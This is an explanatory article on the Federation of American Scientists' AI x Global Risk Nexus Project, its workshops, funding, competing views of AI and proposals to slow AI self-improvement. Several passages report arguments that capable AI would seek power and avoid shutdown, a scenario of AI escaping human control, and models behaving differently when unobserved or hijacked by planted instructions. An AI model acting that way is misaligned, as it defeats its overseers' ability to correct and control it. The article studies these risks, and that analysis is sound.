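# The AI x Global Risk Nexus Project of the Federation of American Scientists

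## What the project is and what it produced

The AI x Global Risk Nexus Project was a program of workshops and policy writing on how artificial intelligence changes dangers that predate it, chiefly nuclear war, biological weapons, cyberattacks and military conflict. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonpartisan think tank in Washington, ran it from September 2024 to May 2026. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies, funded it and helped organize it. The project produced six workshop memos, a briefing booklet and a final report, *Converging Risks* (2026), which brings these subjects together and recommends policies, mainly to the US government.

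Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project founded FAS in November 1945 as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, and it took its present name the following year. Nuclear weapons remain its best-known subject, but its Global Risk Program, which ran this project, also covers pandemics, biological attacks and asteroid collisions. FLI dates from 2014 and is best known for a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development.

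### The basic terms

A global risk here means the possibility of catastrophic harm across many countries. FAS uses stronger words for its Global Risk Program, which it says is concerned with events that could "permanently cripple or destroy humanity". Much of what the workshops discussed is less severe than that. For example, an AI-assisted attack on several countries' power grids would be a catastrophe, but humanity would recover from it.

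Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems available at a given time. The definition has no fixed threshold, so a system at the frontier during the first workshop in early 2025 could be well behind it by the time the final report appeared. FAS concentrates on general-purpose frontier systems rather than narrow tools such as spam filters. These general-purpose systems can write code, analyze scientific papers, plan and use other software.

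A dual-use technology can serve beneficial or harmful ends, depending on the user and the safeguards. Nuclear material, the classic example, can fuel a reactor or a bomb. AI software that finds security flaws can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them. Participants in the project's last workshop thought AI differed from other dual-use technologies because so many different kinds of people could misuse it, even with safeguards in place.

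The last term, sociotechnical system, is the most important to the project's thinking. It means a technology together with the people, rules, incentives and routines that determine how it is used. If a program wrongly reports an incoming missile, for example, the danger depends on who reads the report, how many minutes they have, what other sensors they can check and whether their superiors would tolerate doubt. *Converging Risks* therefore argues that researchers should often study the person and the AI system together. If that is correct, testing a model in isolation cannot settle how risky it is, and someone has to ask the people who know the command center or the laboratory. This is a fair argument for holding workshops, although their results are still not measurements.

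### From the grant to the gala

FAS announced the $1.5 million grant on 11 September 2024. According to its announcement, *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024), the grant was to cover 18 months of expert workshops, fellowships, "policy sprints" and directed research, ending with a global summit in Washington. The Future of Life Institute's public record of the grant, *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)* (2025), gives the same sum and almost the same description.

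The first workshop took place on 27 February 2025. The project's web page, the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* (2025), is dated 14 July 2025, by which time FAS had held two workshops. FAS last changed the page on 26 May 2026, and it was still online in September 2026, four months after the project closed.

The closing day was 20 May 2026, about twenty months after the announcement. FAS scheduled an afternoon of discussion, advertised in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI & Global Risk Capitol Hill Forum* (2026), and an evening gala at the International Spy Museum. In a press release for the gala, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) presented *Converging Risks* and announced awards for the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt; Sneha Revanur, founder of the advocacy group Encode; Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body; and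 Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. A briefing booklet from the Federation of American Scientists (2026), published the same month, shows policymakers how their reading of the risks depends on what kind of technology they take AI to be.

Angela Kellett of the FAS communications staff looked back on the project in *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (FAS, August 2026). Kellett put the gala's attendance at more than 200. Kellett's main lesson was that AI changes the speed, scale and complexity of existing risks and how they interact, rather than simply adding a new kind of risk. FAS goes slightly further in the final report, where it also takes seriously the possibility that AI systems themselves become a threat.

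Jon Wolfsthal launched the project as director of the Global Risk Program, and the memos of January 2026 still name Wolfsthal as its leader. By March Wolfsthal was the "former Director", and Yong-Bee Lim, the program's associate director, had taken over the project, which Lim led through the final report. Oliver Stephenson, who helps to run FAS's work on AI policy, was the other main staff member, and Andrew Reddie, founder of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, was senior advisor. The report's front matter lists these people as a team and gives no byline, so readers cannot tell who wrote which chapter.

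### How the workshops ran

FAS and FLI chose the guests, most of whom worked in Washington policy at think tanks, universities, government agencies, congressional offices, companies and foundations. Guests needed the host's approval to register for at least some of the events, including FAS's *Artificial Intelligence x Nuclear Weapons Reception*.

The first workshop, which was the smallest, dealt with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the group met for a full day without using classified material. One panel worked on definitions, a second on research into high or unknown risks, and a third on how people respond to machines. Two academic specialists then led a discussion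 of China.

The organizers sent out background papers before the later meetings. Stephenson, Lim and Hamza Chaudhry, who leads FLI's work on AI and national security, each wrote one for the biology workshop, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarizes. Stephenson wrote two for the cyber workshop and Chaudhry wrote one, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). FAS turned to outsiders only for the last workshop, on nuclear risks. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) names them as Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

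The largest of these meetings took place in the US Capitol and was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed label for AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people can. It was held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) attributes almost everything to "participants" or "several speakers".

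| Subject | Workshop | Attendance | Memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command, control and communications | 27 February 2025 | 30 | June 2025 |
| Biological risks | 12 June 2025 | over 50 | January 2026 |
| Cyber | 17 July 2025 | over 50 | January 2026 |
| Military integration | 2025 | – | December 2025 |
| AGI | 18 September 2025 | about 80 | January 2026 |
| Nuclear risks | 10 February 2026 | over 60 | March 2026 |

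In the acknowledgments of *Converging Risks*, FAS thanks "over 300 people" who attended the workshops, while an appendix on the project's history gives the number as "several hundred". The figures in the table add up to roughly 270 without the military workshop, so "over 300" is plausible as total attendance. The number of different people may be lower, since specialists tend to attend more than one such workshop. The appendix also records six briefings for policymakers and one for the press.

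The project's records contain inconsistencies. The sign-up page for the *AGI and Global Risks Convening* shows 97 attendees, compared with about 80 in the AGI memo. That memo's introductory page describes the biology workshop, apparently because someone copied the text across. The appendix to the final report lists the sixth workshop as "cross-domain", although the sixth memo concerns nuclear risks. These slips don't affect any argument, but they matter a bit more than they would elsewhere because outsiders have few other ways to learn what happened at the events.

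### What kind of evidence this is

A roundtable collects expert judgment and can show what specialists agree on, where they disagree and what they think nobody knows. No one at these workshops tested a model, ran an experiment or took a formal poll. Phrases such as "participants broadly agreed" come without numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether most participants held a view or only the few who spoke.

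How much that matters depends on the claim. When people who have worked on nuclear command systems report that much of the American equipment is too old to run modern AI, or that they know of no official guidance for judging proposals to add it, their word is good evidence and may be the best publicly available. For claims about what AI enables an attacker to do, an expert's impression is a poor substitute for a controlled comparison of people working with and without the system. The biology group came close to saying this when it named the lack of such evidence as the main obstacle to reducing risk.

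The judgments also become outdated. One participant in the biology workshop complained that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and had used models from 2022. FAS then took seven months to publish the memo on that workshop. The cyber memo took six, and FAS added a note that the ability of AI systems to complete long software tasks had "continued to improve rapidly" since the discussion. The last memo appeared within about a month.

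A recurring theme was that AI capabilities advance faster than anyone's ability to test them. These recurrences are not fully separate confirmations. The groups differed, and their subjects differed a good deal, but the same organizers picked the guests and the questions, a few people wrote most of the background papers, and FAS staff decided afterwards what counted as a finding. In the AGI memo, FAS calls its account a "curated interpretation". The nuclear meeting of February 2026 probably deserves somewhat more weight on this point, because its participants reached a similar view after reading papers by outsiders.

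Selection bias is harder to correct for. Sixty-four people, about a fifth of the stated total, agreed to be named in the final report. Seven of them work at RAND, a large research institute with many government contracts, and several others work at organizations devoted to AI risk. Nobody on the list works for a company that builds frontier models, though FAS writes that such companies took part, and the list does include Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum. People who consider AGI an empty concept have less reason to spend a day discussing its dangers, although FAS reports that some skeptics came. The many policy researchers who took part also have a mild conflict of interest in concluding that the government should fund more research and hire more experts. They may well be right, but one would expect them to reach that conclusion either way.

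Other organizers have given participants more to react to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* describes a day of scenarios that the institute held in April 2025 for more than 60 officials, technical experts and others, on nearly the same subject as FAS's first workshop. Scenarios still yield opinions, but they make people apply a principle such as "keep a human in control" to a particular decision under time pressure, which tends to bring out disagreements that a panel can leave vague.

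The policy proposals in the memos reflect the workshops less directly, because FAS staff drew them up from the discussions and their own later analysis. Memos published after December 2025 present the proposals as options that no participant had necessarily endorsed, while *Converging Risks* presents them as recommendations. That report also cites a good deal of published research, and it is this research, rather than the workshops, that can support its claims about AI capabilities.

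### Who paid, and whether it matters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns on the subject it paid FAS to study. It published the pause letter in 2023. In October 2025, a month after the AGI workshop, it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In late 2026, FLI's home page carried the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and promoted a "Pro-Human AI Declaration".

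*Converging Risks* and the memos carry a disclaimer that the authors speak for themselves and that the funders and workshop guests may disagree with them. The disclaimer is standard and there is no sign that it is false, but it makes FAS's relationship with FLI sound more distant than it was. FLI co-hosted the workshops, one of its employees wrote two of the background papers, and the two organizations jointly thank the participants in the list of contributors. In the press release for the gala, FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, praised the report as a "clear-eyed map" and warned that time to set guardrails was running out.

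The project's central idea was also that of its funder, the Future of Life Institute (FLI). *AI Convergence*, a page on FLI's website, argues that AI can amplify the dangers of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber technology, and that policymakers go wrong by examining each technology in isolation. *Converging Risks* has much the same thesis and a similar name. The agreement between funder and grantee therefore shouldn't be counted as two independent findings. But it doesn't show that FLI dictated anything, because many researchers with no tie to the institute hold the same view, and an organization founded by nuclear scientists could easily reach it on its own.

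The evidence suggests that the project reached its conclusions independently of its funder. FAS respectfully considers the views that AI is overhyped and that it will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, neither of which helps a campaign against superintelligence. It groups its recommendations under six headings, none of which is a pause or a ban. If the money influenced the project, it more likely affected the choice of question. A funder with other interests might have paid for a study of how AI could reduce these same risks. The workshops did discuss that subject, but mostly as the smaller part of the conversation.

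Outside criticism would help settle such doubts, but there is almost none. Web and news searches turn up announcements by the two partners but no independent review of *Converging Risks* and no substantial press report on its findings. Journalists from Axios and Bloomberg attended the gala as moderators. The panel on the report that evening included Daniel Gerstein, a former senior Department of Homeland Security official who sits on the FAS board.

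## Three views of where AI is heading

FAS opens *Converging Risks* by sorting opinion about AI into three camps before turning to weapons, because each camp's forecast leads to different policies. A government that expects AI to disappoint will police fraudulent claims and prepare for a financial crash. One that expects slow adoption will spend on training and institutional reform. One that expects machines to surpass people will try to control computing power and guard data centers. Officials can't avoid assuming some future, so FAS wants them to state which one. It treats the camps as loose groupings, and many people draw on more than one.

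### The mirage view

The mirage view is that AI is overhyped and that its present limits will persist. People who hold it think the only actors that matter are human: investors, executives, officials and users. They attribute AI's apparent breadth to well-chosen demonstrations, tests that companies can game, and the human habit of assuming that fluent text comes from a mind. They compare AI to cryptocurrencies and to its own past, when funders withdrew several times after grand promises failed. They worry most about money pouring into a bubble, agencies buying systems that don't work, and officials neglecting fraud, bias and labor exploitation while they prepare for superintelligence.

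The linguist Emily Bender is among the best-known advocates of this view. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the term "artificial intelligence" to a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, where it grouped quite different problems together and distinguished the researchers from the neighboring field of cybernetics. She argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that putting protein-structure prediction, chess programs and chatbots under one name is part of the sales pitch.

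FAS describes this view in a milder form than some of its advocates hold. In the FAS version, agencies can still benefit from tools sold as AI if they choose the uses carefully and buy with some skepticism. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, think it untenable to acknowledge the harms of these systems while leaving room for "responsible" use.

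### The normal-technology view

The normal-technology view is that AI is powerful but spreads through human institutions over decades, as electricity did. Electricity raised productivity only after owners reorganized their factories, and advocates of this view expect a similar lag with AI. They see the decisive actors as people and organizations working with AI, such as an army or a ministry that rebuilds its routines around new tools. They also take the uneven abilities of today's systems as a sign that these systems work better alongside people than in place of them.

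The name comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The name is easy to misread, so they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Electricity and the internet both count as normal in their sense. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species.

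This camp worries about institutions. A tool that does well in a pilot may fail in messier conditions, staff may defer to it anyway (automation bias), and some states will adopt AI faster and better than others. AI may also let people with little technical skill do what only well-funded groups could do before. This last worry is probably the most serious for global risk.

### The autonomous-power view

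The autonomous-power view is that AI may become an actor in its own right, more capable than humans and hard to control. Developers and governments matter a great deal at first, but may not later. Advocates point to the speed of recent progress, especially in software engineering. If AI systems take over AI research, each generation could help build the next one faster. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), and its extreme form an "intelligence explosion". Advocates also argue on theoretical grounds that a system with almost any ambitious goal would have reasons to seek power and avoid shutdown.

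People in this camp think electricity is a poor precedent for AI, so they compare AI to biological evolution, pandemics or contact with an unfamiliar intelligence. Their main worry is losing control of systems far more capable than humans, with extinction as the worst case. They argue that even a small chance of extinction would justify making the problem a top priority. Many of them also have the highest hopes for AI, since a system able to overpower humanity could presumably also cure many diseases.

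Advocates whom FAS cites include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and FLI's Anthony Aguirre. For the same view, FAS also cites *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, restated the policy that follows from this view in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a reply to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. He argues that development of existentially dangerous AI should wait until people know with high confidence how to build it safely.

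Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks a similar outlook into three predictions: that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that systems far better than people at nearly every mental task will quickly follow, and that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Williams notes that each prediction combines a direction with a speed. The distinction is useful because much of what people offer as evidence for the speed supports only the direction.

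### Six disagreements

FAS finds six disagreements beneath the three views, and the one that matters most is whether AI is, or could become, an actor in its own right. If it is not an actor, plans for keeping it under control look excessive, but if it may become one, plans that deal only with human misuse are incomplete.

The camps also look at different things. One analyst studies a model's test scores, another a ministry's failed purchase, and another the long-run behavior of systems that nobody has built. All of them may be right about what they study, which is one reason the debate is confusing.

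A third disagreement is about the reference class, the set of past cases people use to predict a new one. Comparing AI to cryptocurrency suggests a crash, comparing it to electricity suggests a slow spread, and comparing it to an alien species suggests that no precedent will help much. FAS thinks that many policy disputes follow from these analogies. It may overstate their influence, since people often pick the comparison that suits what they already believe.

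Analysts disagree about which evidence to use. Some extrapolate benchmark trends, while others trust records of deployment, employment and adoption. A third group argues that the worst risks could arrive before any direct evidence of them, and so relies on thought experiments. Analysts also disagree about the pace of change, depending on whether they think invention or adoption holds AI back. A burst of invention at the frontier could change the world quickly if invention is the bottleneck, but would go mostly unused if adoption is.

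Finally, people mean different things by "safety". If an AI agent ran part of a power grid, a specialist in accidents would ask how it handles a heat wave unlike any in its training data. A security specialist would try to hijack it with planted instructions. A specialist in misaligned AI would ask whether it behaves differently when nobody is checking. FAS observes that accident prevention has shaped much of the safety literature, although many questions about global risk involve an intelligent adversary.

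### What a test score shows

Much of the argument about evidence is over how far to trust tests. One of the two problems FAS raises is the capability-reliability gap, the difference between being able to do a task once and doing it consistently enough for people to rely on it. A model may solve a hard coding problem and then fail on a closely related one. FAS takes the idea from work by Stephen Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and others, some of whom founded the normal-technology view, but anyone can measure the gap.

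In November 2026, researchers at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions they had written to be easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). The questions came in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success in several tries was enough, which the researchers call the ceiling. When the models had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants, those five averaged 85.8%. Some of the other models did much worse, with a gap of up to 80 percentage points between ceiling and floor.

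Those figures overstate how often models fail at ordinary tasks, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one model had already gotten wrong. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped far less than with text. The exam also left out tools and long assignments. Still, small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will finish 20 steps without a mistake only about 54% of the time. That may be acceptable when someone can check and correct the work, but not in missile warning.

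The other problem is construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. FAS gives the example of the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. A model's high score doesn't show that it can practice law. A high score doesn't qualify a person to practice law either, but a person who does well usually also has skills the exam doesn't test, like remembering what a client said last week, and nobody can assume this of a model. Similarly, FAS points out that a model's ability to answer exam questions about viruses doesn't show that it can help someone do harmful work in a laboratory.

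FAS adds that low scores can mislead too, because a model may become more dangerous once someone connects it to tools. Errors in benchmarks can also make models look less capable than they are. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, all of which contained flaws such as ambiguous questions, grading mistakes and wrong answers in the answer key. In many cases a model lost credit for a correct solution, so the scores that skeptics cited as a sign of AI's limits were partly the result of these flaws.

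Faulty tests worsen an older problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Officials who act early may lock in weak or misdirected rules, but if they wait, a danger may spread too far to reverse. FAS draws on Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, who advises national security officials to state their predictions and also prepare for them to fail. His advice is sound, but it doesn't settle how long officials should wait for evidence before acting.

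### Setting the mirage view aside

*Converging Risks* mostly uses the normal-technology and autonomous-power views, and keeps the mirage view as a caution against hype about particular products. It explains that questions of global risk are "most visible" through the first two views. This is a weak reason, because a view that makes risks easy to see may still be wrong. If the mirage view were right, AI would add less to global risk than the project supposed.

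The Federation of American Scientists' briefing booklet, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, uses cyberattacks to show how much depends on which view one takes. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype would call the danger overrated. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology might expect defensive tools to spread and contain the danger over the next couple of decades. Someone who expects superintelligence might fear attacks beyond human control in the near future and want a revolutionary approach to regulation.

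Setting the mirage view aside also has a drawback, since hype can make a useless system very dangerous. Early-warning software that doesn't work is a global risk if a general believes the sales claims. FAS covers most of this risk under the normal-technology view, which includes concerns about brittle systems and automation bias. A better reason for setting the mirage view aside than the one FAS gives is that it predicts present limits will persist, and that prediction has done badly since May 2026.

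### What has happened since May 2026

The clearest failure is in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Kelly and colleagues also report a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

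Hardly anyone had expected this. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, the critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

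Other forecasts were also too low. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records in predicting world events, did worst. Todd's sample probably makes the optimists look slightly more accurate than they were, because it leans toward benchmarks and revenue, which are easy to count and have grown fast. Todd had also argued publicly in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But the misses are too large for his sample or his earlier position to fully account for them.

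None of this refutes Bender's argument about the term "artificial intelligence", which was never a forecast, but her argument gives little help to an official who has to decide what these systems can do. It is also still unclear whether the mirage view is right about the finances. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualized revenue by July, well ahead of what superforecasters expected, but that doesn't show that they are profitable. Investors can also create a bubble around a useful product, as they did with railways.

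Proofs are much weaker evidence against the normal-technology view. Todd concedes that AI has had no large effect on output or employment so far, as most forecasters predicted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of human and organizational change will determine how quickly its effects arrive. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify, like a proof, and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

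Kapoor and colleagues plot opinions about AI on two axes, which works better than sorting them into three camps, as *Converging Risks* does. One axis measures how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society, and the other how seriously they take the bottlenecks in its way. They place themselves high on both. In their view, many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics take only the potential seriously. Defenders of existing professions and rules see only the bottlenecks. The FAS scheme makes it harder to see that someone can expect both highly capable AI and slow social change, a position that fits the evidence of 2026 rather well.

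The normal-technology view is in danger of fitting any result. Its advocates could say that institutions were right to wait if AI fails, and that adoption is still slow if it succeeds. They have partly guarded against this. When the disappointing launch of GPT-5 won over some readers in 2025, they warned those readers that they might have misunderstood the thesis, which suggests they weren't relying on AI to stall. They also plan to repeat the research test regularly. If agents began to write papers that good reviewers accept, the view would lose one of its main supports.

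The speed of AI progress has largely matched the autonomous-power view. The *AI 2027* team estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. This is an impressive record for a forecast that many people dismissed as science fiction. But the part of the scenario that matters most for global risk, in which AI takes over AI research and then escapes human control, has not happened.

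Some observers doubt that RSI is close. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Ramez Naam, 2026) gave a skeptic's account of it in September. The same month, Narayanan objected to some readings of an Anthropic chart of how much of the company's research AI now leads. Narayanan pointed out that delegating tasks to AI isn't the same as automating a whole process, and that automating a process needn't speed up progress. AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers, and the gains for people who use the software remain unclear. Narayanan expects people to keep the tasks that are too hard to specify, and thinks this human bottleneck helps them stay in control. Narayanan thinks that control could break under "full RSI", a closed loop without people. The normal-technology and autonomous-power camps therefore share at least the fear of losing control under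 full RSI, even if they disagree about how near it is.

### Five questions for one proposal

FAS offers policymakers five questions to bring out the assumptions behind any proposal:

1. Who or what is the relevant actor: people, people working with AI, or AI systems themselves?
2. What arguments, evidence and historical comparisons does the proposal rest on?
3. What kind of risk or opportunity does it mainly address?
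4. What evidence would support or challenge it?
5. Will that evidence arrive in time to change course, and can anyone speed it up?

Amodei's plan to slow down AI self-improvement is a good test. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve AI more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November, he proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including a "speed limit" under which a company with a significantly more capable new model would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which could grow over time according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026).

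The proposal gives two answers to the question about actors: people and AI models. It binds companies, and Amodei insists that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. But the danger it addresses is a model that builds its successor, which builds another, with no human intervention or understanding. The proposal therefore combines the autonomous-power view of the threat with a fairly ordinary regulatory remedy. It may also appeal to people in the normal-technology camp, since Narayanan had already suggested that closed-loop self-improvement was a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. Someone who holds the mirage view would presumably regard the proposal as advertising.

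Amodei compares the waiting period to a "control rod" in a nuclear reactor, which would keep the loop of AI improving AI from running out of control. But reactor engineers know how fast a chain reaction grows and how much a rod will slow it, and nobody knows either figure for AI research. The argument also depends on Amodei's belief that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and the complaint is fair. A few extra months are valuable if careful engineering can make AI safe soon, but Lifland thinks it will take many years, in which case those months are only a start.

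The waiting period addresses the risk of losing control of AI and does little about other risks. It restricts only how a company uses a new model in its own research, so the company could still sell the model during the wait, and a customer could still misuse it. Amodei addresses those dangers with other principles, including a government power to block releases.

Limited evidence already exists on how much time the proposal would gain. Lifland used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

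| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) | Lifland |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) | Gould and Bostock |

The delays are modest because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In September Amodei had written of gaining "an extra year or two", far longer than any delay in the table. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) harshly criticizes the 14 days and compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. Anthropic has also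 put off a training run by six weeks, which Lifland estimates will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

These figures can't show that the waiting period is needed, because they come from a model that already assumes AI will speed up AI research. They only help estimate how well the waiting period would work if the autonomous-power view is right, and Lifland stresses that they are medians of very wide ranges. The research tests that Kapoor and colleagues run give more direct evidence of whether it is needed. A waiting period would restrain little and probably do little harm if agents keep failing at open-ended research, but even 90 days will look short if they start to succeed.

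The hardest of the five questions is whether the evidence will come in time, because the best evidence will appear inside the companies first. Outsiders would learn of it only from independent evaluators with employee-level access, which Amodei also wants the law to require. Anthropic's trial should show the drawbacks of waiting and whether a company can stick to a wait, but not whether an intelligence explosion is coming. The strongest argument for the proposal may be that it gives evidence more time to arrive, though 90 days is less than half the time FAS took to publish its memo on the biology workshop.

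The five questions reveal the main assumptions here, especially the belief that safety is fairly easy to achieve, but they don't cover how rivals will respond. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause immediately, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and doubts that any slowdown long enough to matter could work without an international agreement. A government considering the waiting period would have to take a position on this dispute, which it could overlook if it relied only on the five questions.

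## Risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence

The five questions bring out what a proposal assumes, but they don't break down the danger it addresses. For that, *Converging Risks* borrows a rule of thumb from US national security, TVC for short:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

FAS gives each factor its own chapter and later sorts its recommendations by the factors they would reduce.

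### What the factors mean

Threat covers the people or groups who might cause harm, and their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, which FAS looks for in institutions and human-machine teams as well as in software and equipment. Consequence covers the resulting harm, including deaths, escalation and lasting damage to institutions. In a ransomware attack on a hospital, for example, the threat is a criminal gang, the vulnerability might be an unpatched server, and the consequence includes patients going without treatment.

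FAS further splits threat into intent times capability, so there is no threat if either is zero. A group that wants to kill thousands but has no means of doing so poses no threat, and neither does a laboratory that has the means but not the intent. AI therefore adds most to the danger from people who have the intent but lack the skill. FAS thinks AI can also make intent harder to judge. If a government lets an AI system make military decisions, its rivals may misread the system's behavior as a sign of what the government wants.

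This split suits attacks better than accidents. A false missile warning could start a war that nobody intended, and intent has no sensible value in that case.

The formula became popular through US homeland security. After the attacks of September 2001, the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to decide which of many possible targets to protect. In its glossary, the *Risk Lexicon*, DHS (2010) calls risk a "function of" threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, which doesn't require multiplying them. But DHS also gives the usual way to quantify them. Threat is the likelihood that someone attempts an attack, and vulnerability is the likelihood that an attempted attack succeeds. Multiplying the two gives the likelihood of a successful attack, and multiplying that by the loss gives the expected loss. For accidents and natural disasters, DHS takes threat to be the likelihood that the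 hazard occurs, which avoids the problem with intent.

The DHS measures are narrower than the definitions in *Converging Risks*, which defines threat as a set of actors and vulnerability as a set of weaknesses. Actors and weaknesses are not numbers that can be multiplied, so calculating risk with the formula requires the DHS measures.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 2% chance that someone attempts a certain attack, that an attempt has a 30% chance of succeeding, and that a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. The expected toll is 0.02 × 0.3 × 1,000, or 6 deaths a year. Now suppose AI raises each factor by half, to 3%, 45% and 1,500 deaths. The expected toll rises to about 20 deaths a year, 3.375 times as many. Defenders would then have to cut the chance of success to about 13% to bring the expected toll back to 6.

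This compounding matters to the project because FAS argues that AI may affect all three factors at once. AI can strengthen attackers, make systems harder to understand and leave less time to respond. Three moderate increases could therefore multiply into a large increase in risk, even if specialists who each study one factor see only a moderate change.

The calculation is less reliable when nobody knows how large the effects will be. Say there is a 50% chance that AI changes nothing and a 50% chance that it doubles every factor. On average each factor rises by half, as before, and multiplying those averages again gives about 20 deaths. But the two possible outcomes are 6 and 48 deaths, which average 27. Multiplying averages gives too low an answer here because the factors rise together or not at all.

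An expected toll also doesn't show how large each disaster would be. In the original example, about six years in every 1,000 would each have 1,000 deaths, and the rest would have none. A one-in-a-billion yearly chance of killing six billion people has the same expected toll of 6. Most people who work on global risk would consider that far worse, because civilization might not recover from the loss of most of humanity. The project would need a broader measure of consequence than a count of deaths to capture this difference.

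### Polio and arms control

The main advantage of multiplying the three factors is that lowering any one of them lowers the overall risk. FAS illustrates this with polio, which once rated high on all three because the virus spread widely, most people were susceptible, and the disease could be severe. Vaccination made people less vulnerable and also reduced the threat, since the virus had fewer people to spread through. Polio still exists and has no cure, but the risk has fallen dramatically.

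The other example is nuclear arms control. Hotlines, confidence-building measures and early-warning protocols made the superpowers less vulnerable to misreading each other and starting a war by accident. Treaties limited the size of arsenals, and therefore the potential consequences of a war. FAS cites New START as its example of a Cold War treaty, although the United States and Russia signed it in 2010. None of these measures required either side to give up its hostile intentions, which would have been much harder.

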